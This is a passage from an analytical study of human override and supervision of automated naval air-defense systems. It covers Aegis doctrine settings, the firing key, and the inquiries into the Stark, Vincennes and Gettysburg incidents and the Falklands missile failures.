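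After launch, the tracker followed both the target and the missile. Seaforces Online's *Sea Wolf SAM missile* explains that the system constantly measured the angle between them and sent the missile steering commands by microwave. The missile therefore relied on the ship throughout its flight, whereas nobody can redirect a Phalanx round after it leaves the barrel. Given this guidance method, the missile would presumably have missed if the crew had stopped the commands, but the crew's actual procedure for stopping a firing is uncertain from public sources.

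Unlike the Phalanx mounting, Sea Wolf had IFF equipment on its air search radar, so the system could challenge an aircraft before ranking it. On the first tracker, an operator could also use a television camera to follow a low-flying target by hand. The later Type 911 tracker had a camera only so that the Missile Director, who supervised the engagement, could confirm the target by eye and keep a record.

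The camera gave the director evidence that a radar fault could not affect, but only if he could see the target clearly. He also had little time to use it, because a missile approaching at 300 meters per second covers three kilometers in ten seconds. After the change of tracker, he could no longer track a low target himself when the radar tracked it poorly.

### The rules a crew writes for Aegis

Aegis, which the US Navy first fielded in 1983, connects a warship's main radar, computers and weapons. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, calls it the Navy's first system that could react fully automatically to intense air attack. Crews control it partly through *doctrine statements*, which are rules that set an automatic action for any track meeting certain conditions, such as limits on speed, height, direction and presumed identity. Operators use similar statements to manage the radar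 and the weapons control program.

The fullest public account of how crews use these rules is Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). Scharre interviewed Captain Pete Galluch, who then ran the Navy's Aegis training center and had commanded the destroyer *Ramage*. Galluch told him that a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors starts drafting the rules months before a deployment. The board considers the ship's missions and the weapons the ship is likely to face, and the captain approves the rules. A ship in the Persian Gulf might therefore have different rules from one in the western Pacific.

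Only the captain may activate the rules, unless he has delegated that authority in writing to the tactical action officer. Crews prepare some rules for occasions when they have time to examine each threat, and others for a raid that would overwhelm them. The captain can activate a package of these raid rules with one button.

Galluch said a ship never sails with weapons doctrine active unless its crew expects a fight, and that he had been comfortable going for months without any. He saw a use for it because a watch of ten or twelve people can handle one or two missiles manually, but may miss some if they are also controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and firing at patrol boats.

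Scharre describes four settings:

- In *manual*, the crew carries out the engagement directly.
- *Semi-Auto* automates part of the firing solution, and a person makes the final decision.
- *Auto SM* automates more of the work, but a person must still act before the weapon fires.
- *Auto-Special* fires at any track that meets the rule unless a person stops it.

The first three settings are management by consent, while Auto-Special is management by exception once the weapons are live. A captain can apply different settings to different threats at the same time, for example Auto SM to aircraft and Auto-Special to cruise missiles.

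### One track under each setting

Suppose a crew has written a rule to engage any track within 20 km that is flying faster than 200 meters per second, below 300 meters, and on a course that will pass within 2 km of the ship, unless the crew has identified it as friendly. A friendly aircraft flies directly toward the ship at 250 meters per second, 60 meters above the sea. Its transponder has failed, so it does not answer IFF challenges.

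The aircraft meets the rule at 20 km. If the interceptor averages 600 meters per second and must hit no closer than 5 km, the crew has to launch within about 52 seconds. The preparation times below are invented, but they fit a demonstration Scharre saw, in which a manual shot took well under a minute, Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and Auto-Special fired within a few seconds.

| Setting | Time to prepare and fire | Spare time to check | Where a person can intervene |
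|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 40 s | 12 s | At any step, by not carrying it out |
| Semi-Auto | 18 s | 34 s | By refusing the final decision to fire |
| Auto SM | 10 s | 42 s | By withholding the last action |
| Auto-Special | 5 s | None before launch | By blocking the launch within 5 s, or aborting the missile in flight |

A 20-second radio call to the pilot would not fit into the 12 seconds left in manual mode, but it would fit easily in Semi-Auto or Auto SM. Automating the preparation gives the crew more time to check the target, provided that they use it for that and a person still has to release the weapon.

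In Auto-Special, the missile launches after five seconds and reaches the aircraft about 22 seconds later, roughly 13 km from the ship. If the crew starts the radio call as soon as the aircraft meets the rule, the pilot's answer arrives 15 seconds after launch. That leaves about seven seconds to destroy the missile, and any confusion about the answer would use them up.

The operator could also prevent the launch by changing the track's identity to friendly, so that the rule no longer applied. But he would have to know within five seconds that the missing IFF reply was misleading.

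### The firing key and the order to hold fire

Aegis ships have a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch that can block firing whatever rules are active. In Scharre's account, a red light means the weapons cannot fire, and turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes them live. With the key at red or removed, no voltage can reach the weapons to launch them. This is a stronger safeguard than another instruction to the computer because a software error cannot bypass it.

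*Hold fire* is an emergency order in US air defense to stop firing and, if possible, to keep missiles already in flight from reaching the target. Turning the key can only stop further firing. To demonstrate how a missile in flight could be stopped, Galluch's crew pressed an abort button after a simulated launch in Auto-Special, and the missile disappeared from the radar display within a few seconds.

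Scharre noticed that the crew kept the key at red even with Auto-Special active. When a simulated threat appeared, Galluch ordered the key turned to green, and the missile launched. The tactical action officer immediately turned the key back to red. Scharre took this as evidence that the sailors respected the automation without trusting it.

The demonstration is limited evidence about management by exception, because nothing could fire until the officer turned the key, which was a form of consent. A crew is managing by exception only if the key is already at green when a track appears. In a raid with many missiles, the crew might have to leave the key at green, which would put at risk any friendly aircraft that matched the rule. The demonstration also used simulated tracks that the sailors expected.

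Older Navy teaching material supports the idea of a separate barrier. FAS's copy of *Weapon Posture 1*, a slide from a course for naval officers that cites a 1994 tactical note, describes a readiness condition in which the captain may allow automatic tracking and engagement, but the ship cannot fire until operators take further action. FAS's copy of *Battle Group Operations* lists the same posture for air and surface warfare in the US Fifth Fleet. The Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes manual operation as typical for electronic warfare, and automatic and semi-automatic modes as variations. The teaching material and the specification both fit Galluch's account of ships that seldom leave automatic firing enabled.

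Sources from 2025 and 2026 confirm the broad arrangement. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an official Navy article, describes automated responses faster than human reactions and says the Navy has worked to make Phalanx coordinate with Aegis. It does not name the modes a crew can select. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists both systems among weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. The Navy's job standards for fire controlmen still include analyzing air contacts (MyNavyHR, 2025). The account of the four Aegis settings and how the key works comes mainly from Scharre's book, and current procedures may differ. The values captains set in their rules are not public.

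### Is writing the rule a form of human control?

Scharre argues that Aegis captures the captain's intent, whereas crews of the land-based Patriot system in 2003 chose among a few modes that designers had written years earlier. On an Aegis ship, the person responsible may have nearly two decades' experience and months to think about the rules. Fowler had similarly asked in 1961 that commanders understand and approve the criteria in a program. A rule also stays the same when the crew is tired or in a gun battle. Scharre believes that well-made doctrine would not have fired on the airliner that the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, because the airliner was answering IFF and flying a commercial route.

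A captain can also test a rule, which he cannot do with his own judgment under attack. When a ship reaches its area, the crew activates the rules with the firing key at red, watches for ordinary traffic that would trigger them, and checks how the rules overlap. If an airliner's usual descent would trigger a rule, the crew can find out without endangering anyone.

But the test covers only the traffic that passes during it. Suppose one aircraft in 2,000 has a fault that makes it match the rule. A crew that watches 100 aircraft has about a 5 percent chance of seeing at least one with the fault. A test in which no errors appear is therefore weak evidence about rare ones, and it may show very little about a later battle with different aircraft, damaged equipment and enemy jamming.

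The captain also decides without knowing the particular target. The rule in the example applies equally to an enemy missile and a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder, because both meet every condition. The captain accepted some risk to aircraft like this one, and may not have considered how large the risk was, but he never decided to fire on this particular aircraft. Someone who recognized the pilot's voice on the radio would have a good reason to hold fire that the rule doesn't include.

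The captain does not always make this choice calmly. He may approve a package of rules in port, but he activates it when he thinks a raid has begun, and someone must remember to deactivate it afterward. Galluch accepted that captains constantly balance readiness to fire against the chance of an inadvertent shot.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Aegis is a partial exception because its crews can keep changing their rules, but those rules can use only information that the designers made available to the program.

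Writing a rule therefore gives people control over how the ship treats a class of targets, and this is sometimes better than making a hurried decision about each one. But it is not an override, because the rule determines what the machine will do if nobody intervenes. An override requires a person who can turn the key, abort the missile or correct the track in the few seconds available.

Scharre relies on that person too. In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, an interview with the US Army magazine Army AL&T, he rejects the idea that decades with Aegis have already shown how to use weapons without real-time supervision. He argues that the comparison would require a crew to select Auto-Special, point the ship at enemy territory and leave. His question about an Aegis operating with no human supervision was the only one in four hours that Captain Galluch could not answer immediately. Galluch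 then suggested building and testing such a system gradually, and he expected a serious accident early on.

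## Inquiries into engagements that people decided: Stark, Vincennes and Gettysburg

Serious accidents have also happened with people in charge of every weapon, including three involving US crews between 1987 and 2024. The crew of the frigate *Stark* did not fire at a real attacker. The crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, and the crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy fighter and nearly hit another. No machine failed to carry out an order to stop in any of these cases.

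### USS Stark, 1987

On May 17, 1987, *Stark* was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. Iraqi pilots often flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, and American crews were used to seeing them. That evening an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at *Stark*. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. Iraq said its pilot had made a mistake.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's formal investigation, which he completed the following month. His findings give roughly this sequence, counted back from the first hit:

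| Time before the first hit | What was happening | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| About an hour | A US radar aircraft was tracking an Iraqi fighter heading south and passing its position to ships | The watch told the captain |
| 11 minutes | *Stark*'s own radar picked up the fighter about 70 nautical miles away | The watch followed it as a routine contact |
| 6 minutes | A receiver picked up the fighter's radar | A sailor asked whether to send a radio warning, and the tactical action officer (TAO) told him to wait |
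| 4 minutes | The fighter turned toward the ship, about 32 miles away | Nobody in the combat information center noticed the turn |
| 2 minutes | The pilot fired the first missile from about 22 miles | The watch realized that the fighter was closing and sent for the captain |
| The last minute | The missiles were approaching just above the sea | The watch sent two radio warnings and began to ready the ship's defenses |
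| A few seconds | The first missile came into view | A lookout reported it |

The ship had several defenses, but none was ready. The Phalanx gun was on standby, and because it was mounted toward the stern, the ship's superstructure blocked its view of the incoming missiles. The TAO could have ordered a turn to give the gun and its fire control radar a clear view, but he did not. The crew did not arm the launchers for chaff (clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar) until the last minute, and one weapons console was unmanned. *Stark*'s crew never fired a weapon or launched a decoy.

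On the first of the four tests, information, the watch was well placed to notice the fighter's turn, because the radar displayed it correctly. They missed it because they weren't expecting an attack or watching for one. However, none of the ship's radars detected the missiles.

The crew also had time to respond. An Exocet flying at about 300 meters per second takes more than two minutes to cover 22 nautical miles, and the fighter had turned two minutes before the pilot fired. A radio warning takes perhaps 20 seconds, so the watch could have sent several and still readied the gun, but most of the time had passed before the crew knew they needed to act.

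Both the controls and the crew's readiness failed. The TAO had the authority to defend the ship, and Sharp found that the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire without waiting to be hit. But the TAO could make little use of that authority with the gun on standby and facing the wrong way. The captain was outside the combat information center when the fighter turned, and his executive officer was there but had come to discuss administrative matters.

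*Stark*'s weapons needed the crew's consent to fire, so the crew's failure to act left the ship undefended. This does not show that the captain should have left Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun could not have fired at these missiles unless the ship turned, and airliners and friendly helicopters were also flying over the Gulf.

After the attack on *Stark*, the Navy revised its rules of engagement to stress a captain's duty to defend the ship before an enemy fired. The change was reasonable, but it lowered the threshold for firing and made captains more likely to fire on a craft that posed no threat.

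### USS Vincennes, 1988: seven minutes

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The Airbus was carrying 290 people to Dubai and had left 27 minutes late.

Captain Will Rogers and his crew had reason to expect an attack, because the Navy had warned them that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas and might strike around July 4. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could compare the data the ship's system had recorded on tape with the crew's testimony.

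| Minutes after takeoff | What the system recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A new track, number 4474, about 47 nautical miles away and sending a civilian IFF code | The identification supervisor challenged it and began checking airline schedules |
| 1 to 3 | The same aircraft, now numbered 4131, climbing along a commercial air route | The supervisor did not find the flight in the schedule, and the ship began radio warnings |
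| 3 to 4 | Still only the civilian code | The supervisor reported a military code, and others began calling the aircraft an F-14 |
| 4 to 5 | The aircraft still climbing toward the ship | Rogers told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, and they agreed if he warned it first |
| 5 to 6 | The aircraft passing 20 miles | Rogers held fire, and the warnings continued |
| 6 to 7 | The aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet at some 380 knots | A petty officer repeatedly reported it descending and gaining speed |
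| A little over 7 | Two missiles leaving the ship, with the aircraft about 10 miles away | Rogers had turned the firing key |

The missiles killed everyone aboard. Fogarty calculated that Rogers had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. For part of that time, Rogers was also directing the surface fight. One of the ship's two guns jammed, and he ordered a hard turn at about 30 knots to bring the other to bear. The deck tilted, and books and loose equipment fell around the crew on watch.

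### Three mistakes about one track

The military code that the supervisor attributed to the airliner was a real reply, probably from another aircraft. An IFF operator could set a *range gate*, a window that accepts replies only from a chosen distance. The supervisor set his gate over the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas and left it there for about 90 seconds as the aircraft flew away. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas had probably answered the challenge.

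The track number changed because two ships had tracked the airliner separately, *Vincennes* as 4474 and the frigate *Sides* as 4131. When the ships' computers recognized that both tracks were one aircraft, they kept 4131. The system then reused 4474 for a US Navy aircraft far from the fight. If someone on *Vincennes* asked for the height of 4474, they would have received the height of that other aircraft, which was descending. Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma discussed this problem in a 2001 paper on data quality in two disasters.

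This would explain why the watch heard about a descent that the airliner never made, but nobody can now show that the petty officer who reported it was reading the wrong track. Fogarty instead thought the petty officer had become convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and had unconsciously fitted the numbers to that belief. He called this "scenario fulfillment" and wrote that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role".

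Rogers had heard that the aircraft was sending a military code and that it was diving toward the ship. If Fogarty was right, the first report had led to the second, so they were not two separate signs of an attack, and Rogers had less evidence than he thought.

Rogers heard one contrary opinion, from an officer behind him who said that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers acknowledged the remark, but the officer offered no new evidence, and the reports of a descent that followed were urgent and specific.

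The radio warnings were a poor test of whether the aircraft was hostile. The crew sent seven on a military emergency frequency, which the airliner had no equipment to receive, and three on the civilian emergency frequency. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization, which investigated separately, noted that the airliner's pilots might not have recognized that the civilian-frequency warnings were meant for them. The ship described the aircraft partly by its speed over the ground, while the pilots' instruments showed airspeed. The crew took the silence as evidence of hostility, although many innocent aircraft would have been silent too.

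### What the inquiry found, and what its critics added

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its records were accurate. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report and thought Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had. The Navy disciplined nobody. The inquiry's findings on stress led the Navy to fund research on how crews make decisions under pressure.

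A system can work as designed even if the design is poor. The large screens in the combat information center showed where the aircraft was but not how high. An operator could find the height on a small readout at his own console, but the readout did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To work that out, he had to remember one number, wait for the next and compare them, in a tilting room, while listening to several conversations at once. An arrow beside the track would have shown the climb immediately. Fogarty and Crowe accepted part of this criticism and recommended improvements to the displays.

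The 1916 rangekeeper was better on this point because its operator could see two pointers disagree. The crew of *Vincennes* had far better information about the airliner, but they had to do mental arithmetic to notice the most important part of it.

In *Trapped in the Net* (1997), Gene Rochlin, who studied large technical organizations at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to treating the shootdown mainly as operator error. He argued that the Navy had placed a system built for war on the open ocean in crowded coastal waters, and had given its crew more information than they could interpret in the time available. This explains the pressure on the crew better than Fogarty's account does. But better displays might have corrected the particular mistake even in the same waters.

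There is also some evidence that the displays could be read correctly. Commander David Carlson and his watch aboard *Sides* followed the same aircraft with less advanced equipment, and Carlson judged that it was not a threat. The comparison is imperfect because *Sides* was not in a gunfight or directly in the aircraft's path, but it shows that the information reaching the two ships was sufficient for a correct decision.

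In 1992 *Newsweek* published an investigation by John Barry and Roger Charles, who accused the Navy of a cover-up. They reported that *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian territorial waters when she fired, which the public version of Fogarty's report had not made clear. Crowe confirmed the ship's position but denied the cover-up. The disclosure does not change what the data tapes recorded about the airliner, but it does matter in judging how much of the crew's stress resulted from Rogers's earlier choice to pursue the gunboats, which Fogarty's minute-by-minute account of the air track could not show.

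*Vincennes* passes more of the four tests than *Stark*. The recorded track was correct, and anyone on the watch could have looked at it in a few seconds of the 3 minutes and 40 seconds available. The control also worked, since Rogers could have stopped the engagement by not turning the key, and he had full authority to do so. But he had no reason to doubt his watch, and he could not check every report himself while fighting the gunboats.

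He had said he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited until the aircraft was 10 miles away, which at 380 knots gave him about another minute and a half. He spent that time receiving more reports from the same people about the same track, so the delay brought him no independent evidence.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024: the night of the shootdown

*Gettysburg* was protecting the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea from the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed group in Yemen. Her captain, Justin Hodges, was also the carrier group's Air and Missile Defense Commander (U.S. Navy, *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony*, 2025), so he was responsible for defending every ship in the group against air attack.

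The Navy published its investigation on December 4, 2025, with heavy redactions. Press reports disagree about its length. Air Force Times gives 152 pages, while RNA Media's *US Navy Friendly-Fire Shootdown In Red Sea Exposes Deep Strain* (2025) gives 600. The larger figure may include attachments or the three other *Truman* investigations released that day. Air Force Times has the more detailed account and gives its times in Zulu, the military name for Greenwich time. The ship fired on December 21 in Zulu time, which was December 22 in the Red Sea.

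The carrier launched strikes on Yemen at around 5 p.m. The group had no Link 16, the network its ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities, from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy had expected. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to one US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

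Commanders then reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defense, which surprised Hodges so much that he called his superiors to object. When the aircraft began returning, people on *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. But two F/A-18F Super Hornets, two-seat fighters, were still flying near the carrier. The system labelled them "unknown", and the watch mistook them for cruise missiles.

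| Zulu time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:25 p.m. | *Gettysburg* fired a missile at the first Super Hornet, whose crew saw it turn toward them and ejected before it hit |
| Also 11:25 | The carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had called a cruise missile |
| Soon afterward | Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us" |
| 92 seconds after the first shot | *Gettysburg* fired at a second Super Hornet, and the missile passed close behind it |
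| After the second shot | The crew prepared to fire at a third aircraft, until somebody aboard shouted "abort" |
| About 11:30 | The group's battle watch captain had still given no order to stop |

The 92-second interval and the shout come from WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). The order of the lawyer's observation, the voice call and the second shot is less certain than it may appear in the table, because Air Force Times does not give the time of each to the second. The two airmen in the first aircraft survived with no serious injuries.

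### What Gettysburg's watch did not know

The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the symptoms that watchstanders described: old replies stayed on the screen, replies from the newest secure mode did not appear, and replies were not matched to the tracks from the ship's cooperative radar network. Figures for how often this happened are unreliable. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an average of 11 failures a day, but the number comes from another outlet's account.

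A new watch had just taken over, and nobody had told them that IFF was faulty that night, according to The Washington Times (2025). They therefore misjudged what a missing reply meant.

Suppose one in ten unidentified aircraft approaching a ship is hostile, no hostile aircraft gives a valid IFF reply, and one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to reply even when IFF works. A missing reply then raises the chance that the aircraft is hostile from 10 percent to about 69 percent. If a fault also hides half of the valid replies, a missing reply raises it to only about 17 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a crew could draw opposite conclusions from the same screen, depending on whether they knew about the fault.

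Other checks had failed at about the same time. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing on *Gettysburg*. The carrier's E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft overhead, was also having radar trouble. The watch had little sense of when to expect the fighters. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that the watch did not understand the plan for the aircraft's departure and return. *Gettysburg* had taken no part in planning the strike.

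Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, offered a more technical explanation before the investigation came out. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, on the site Station HYPO, he wrote that the missile system automatically challenges a target before launch and will not fire if it gets a valid reply. By his account, the machine should have stopped the engagement. But the ship's software had faults, which the Navy had not disclosed to the crew, that could delay IFF replies, position messages from friendly aircraft and reports from the electronic warfare operators.

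Eyer also described two people on *Gettysburg* who had evidence that the aircraft was friendly. One had received a valid IFF reply before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar track. The other recognized the fighter's radar signal but, Eyer believed, reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the software held up his report. On the carrier, a woman said over the air defense circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but she did not repeat it forcefully enough to be heard.

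Eyer relied on unnamed sources, and the public version of the investigation does not confirm every detail of his account. But his description of the software faults fits later statements by Navy officials, who told reporters that the IFF problem affected the whole fleet. His claim that the shootdown was inevitable is less well supported, since by his own account several people could have prevented it by speaking up.

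### Five minutes without an order

The investigators similarly found that watchstanders across the carrier group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The watchstanders had failed to provide what the Navy calls *forceful backup*, which means challenging a superior's mistake and persisting until he responds.

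The carrier group used what Eyer calls "command by negation". *Gettysburg*'s captain could act without asking for approval, and the admiral or his battle watch captain would step in only to stop him. This was management by exception, with a senior officer supervising people instead of a machine. The firing continued because the commander did not object.

The battle watch captain said nothing for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. A hold-fire order could hardly have saved the first aircraft, since a missile was already on its way, but he had 92 seconds before the second launch. The order takes only a few seconds, so even a cautious officer had time to ask *Gettysburg* what she was shooting at before giving it. The investigators found that the admiral should have prevented the second shot.

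Other people did call for a cease-fire. TWZ reports that the ship's crew ignored these calls or did not hear them, and that the carrier and cruiser were giving aircrews conflicting information. The public record doesn't show which calls the crew didn't hear and which they heard but dismissed. A clearer radio circuit would help with unheard calls, but preventing crews from dismissing calls would need better training or more trust between the ships.

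The shout of "abort" is the clearest successful override in the three cases. It worked because it reached the people at the consoles before they fired, and it required no new device or higher rank. The released material does not show who shouted, or whether that person had recognized the third aircraft or had only realized that something was badly wrong.

Accounts differ on what happened to the second missile. AP reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, and The Washington Times reports that it deactivated. Fox News had reported in December 2024 that the Navy was examining whether the ship's crew had switched off the missile's guidance. The aircraft's crew saw the motor burn out and the missile pass one or two plane-lengths behind them, then explode in the water. The burnt-out motor is weak evidence of an abort, because a missile of this type normally coasts for the last part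 of its flight. If somebody on *Gettysburg* did send an abort command, that would be a second successful override, but the public evidence is too contradictory to count it.

*Gettysburg* is a mixed case under the four tests. People in the group had correct information from outside the faulty system, but it did not reach the captain in a form that made him stop. There was time to prevent the second shot and, the investigators believed, the first. The controls worked, several people had the authority to stop the firing, and anyone could raise the alarm. The crew's readiness was poorer. WHRO reports that some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours, and the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. The group had also cut a planned ten-day training exercise at sea to two days because there weren't enough supply ships to refuel it.

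### The Navy's judgment and what it withheld

The investigators held Hodges chiefly responsible. *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) quotes their finding that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". (TWZ has "responsible" instead of "reasonable", apparently a copying error.) They found that he had low situational awareness and his team could not help him regain it. They also faulted sailors at several levels for relying too much on the ship's technology.

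This judgment is harsher than Crowe's of Rogers, although the two captains had made a similar mistake. Crowe asked mainly whether Rogers had acted reasonably on what his watch told him. The *Gettysburg* investigators measured Hodges's decision against the "totality of information" available, including what he had not noticed, and found that he could have understood and reduced the equipment problems beforehand. That standard suits a captain who was responsible for the whole group's air defense and had weeks of warning about IFF. But it is easier to apply after investigators have collected all the information than it was to meet that night.

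U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup, and poor cohesion across the group as the causes, and does not mention the equipment. Yet Navy officials told reporters the same day that the Navy had started 15 training initiatives and had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis, including the IFF problem. The Navy evidently thought the software needed urgent repair.

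Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the commander who signed off on the investigation, accepted some of the blame. Air Force Times quotes him as admitting that he failed to assess the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency. An admiral who knew about both could have kept *Gettysburg* out of the air defense role until the crew had fixed the IFF or practiced working without it.

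The Navy redacted the names of those responsible and many of the conclusions. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, a senior official told reporters that penalties ranged from making sailors requalify for their posts to proceedings under military law, but would not say who received them. Hodges had handed over command in January 2025, in what the Navy presented as an ordinary change of command after about two years.

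For a study of override, the missing technical details matter more than the names. The public version does not let readers reconstruct what each console displayed, and the *Vincennes* tapes were so valuable because they did. Readers can therefore tell that the watch misidentified the fighters, but not how visible the mistake was on the screen.

### The decisions that nobody investigates

None of these inquiries can show how often crews get such decisions right. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times by the night of the shootdown, and Navy officials said that over 30 warships had taken part in the fighting. Crews on those ships must have correctly identified many friendly aircraft. If they shot down one of every 1,000 friendly aircraft they assessed, the system would be alarmingly unsafe, whereas one in 100,000 would look more like a rare failure. The Navy has not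 published the counts needed to calculate the rate.

Causes are hard to establish for the same reason. The investigators list fatigue, poor training and faulty links, but crews often work under these conditions without incident. *Gettysburg*'s IFF and Link 16 had failed before without leading to a shootdown, and *Stark*'s watch had probably treated other Iraqi aircraft just as casually before May 17 without harm. To know how much each fault raised the risk, the Navy would have to compare the night of each incident with similar nights that ended safely.

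Investigators also know from the start what the aircraft turned out to be. Sharp knew that the aircraft had attacked *Stark*, so the crew's failure to warn it looked negligent. Fogarty knew that *Vincennes* had shot down an airliner, so every sign that it was climbing looked obvious. If a crew had fired on an aircraft that didn't answer and it had proved hostile, the crew would probably have been praised for its speed, even if it had checked no more carefully than the crew of *Vincennes* did.

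Correct decisions to hold fire leave even less evidence. A crew that decides a track is harmless returns to its other duties, and the pilot may never find out that anyone considered shooting. The judgment aboard *Sides* is on the record only because *Vincennes* fired at the same aircraft.

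## Incidents in which the system acted, or failed to act, against the crew's intention

In the Falklands War of 1982, several British crews knew that the approaching aircraft were Argentine bombers and wanted to fire, but their missile systems failed during the attack. In later accidents, the Phalanx gun and the land-based Patriot missile hit friendly ships and aircraft. A person gave the order to fire in some of those accidents, even though the machine appeared to be out of control.

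### Sea Dart and Sea Wolf off the Falklands

The Royal Navy sent its ships out in pairs. A destroyer with the longer-range Sea Dart missile would shoot at aircraft from a distance, and a frigate with Sea Wolf would stay close to it and protect both ships from any aircraft that got through. Sea Dart homed on radar energy reflecting off the target, so the destroyer's tracking radar had to lock on and stay locked. This was difficult when an aircraft flew low in front of land, because the radar also received echoes from the ground.

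On May 12 the destroyer *Glasgow* and the frigate *Brilliant* were off Port Stanley when eight Skyhawk light bombers attacked in two waves. *Glasgow*'s Sea Dart did not fire at the first wave. The Royal Naval Association's *12 May* says the system failed to launch its missiles, while HMS Broadsword's *Falklands 82*, a book by the crew of another Sea Wolf frigate, says only that Sea Dart could not engage aircraft coming in low over the land. The cause could have been an equipment fault or an ordinary limit of the radar. According to The Gazette, the British government's official journal, *Brilliant*'s Sea Wolf missiles destroyed two aircraft, and a third crashed while trying to evade.

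When the second wave arrived, *Brilliant*'s Sea Wolf system reset itself and her crew could not fire. A bomb went through *Glasgow*'s engine room and out of the other side without exploding.

Sea Wolf's television camera gave crews a manual alternative. Leading Seaman Ball, a missile aimer, used it aboard *Broadsword* on May 21, when nearby hills kept the system from working properly. He saw four aircraft coming in low and fired at what HMS Broadsword calls "nothing more than a black dot on the screen". The missile exploded under one aircraft's wing. Several people on the flight deck were looking in that direction but had not seen the aircraft until then.

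*Brilliant* may have used the same method for her successes on May 12, but accounts differ on whether her aimer fired in television mode or the system fired automatically. Ball's shot is better evidence for the manual mode because he succeeded where the automatic tracking was struggling. However, he already had the aircraft on his screen when he decided to fire, and an aimer who first had to find the target would have needed longer.

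### One target becomes two

On May 25 *Broadsword* and the destroyer *Coventry* were north of Pebble Island, in the west of the Falklands. They were patrolling 10 to 15 miles offshore as a compromise, although the Navy had judged that Sea Dart needed to be at least 15 miles from land to engage attacking aircraft. *Coventry* had already shot down two Skyhawks that day as they climbed away from the islands.

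In the afternoon four more Skyhawks came in two pairs. *25th May 1982*, a detailed reconstruction on a website about HMS *Coventry*, reports that *Broadsword*'s radar picked them up about 10 miles away as they crossed the tip of Pebble Island. *Coventry*'s radar could not find them against the land, but her lookouts saw the first pair at about 8 miles. If the aircraft were flying at 480 knots, the crews had 60 to 75 seconds to respond.

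*Broadsword* locked Sea Wolf on to what seemed to be one target. Just before the system was ready to fire, the target became two contacts of equal priority. The computer reset and the launcher swung back to its stowed position. The crew tried to aim it at the two contacts but ran out of time. One bomb bounced off the sea, came up through the flight deck, wrecked the ship's helicopter and left the ship without exploding inside it.

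A radar can easily show two aircraft flying close together as one. If they are 30 meters apart, the angle between them is less than 0.2 degrees from 10 kilometers away, but almost 0.9 degrees from 2 kilometers. The radar is therefore likely to separate them only when they are near, when the crew has the least time to recover from a reset. If the radar separated them at 4 kilometers, the crew had about 16 seconds at the speed assumed above.

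Sea Wolf's designers had expected single missiles. *Broadsword*'s crew had tested the system on May 16 by shooting down two 4.5-inch shells fired by another British ship, so it could hit something much smaller than a Skyhawk. But it had no way to choose between two equally dangerous targets. A person would have picked one, since hitting one aircraft was better than hitting none.

Other accounts of the failure differ. HMS Broadsword says that the aircraft were so low and close together that the tracker could not form a clear track. The Royal Navy's (2021) history of the day says that neither ship could get a missile lock. The website's explanation is the most specific, but the crew's book is by people who were there. In all three accounts the crew meant to fire and could not. None mentions an attempt to use television mode, which would have been of little use until the launcher had swung back.

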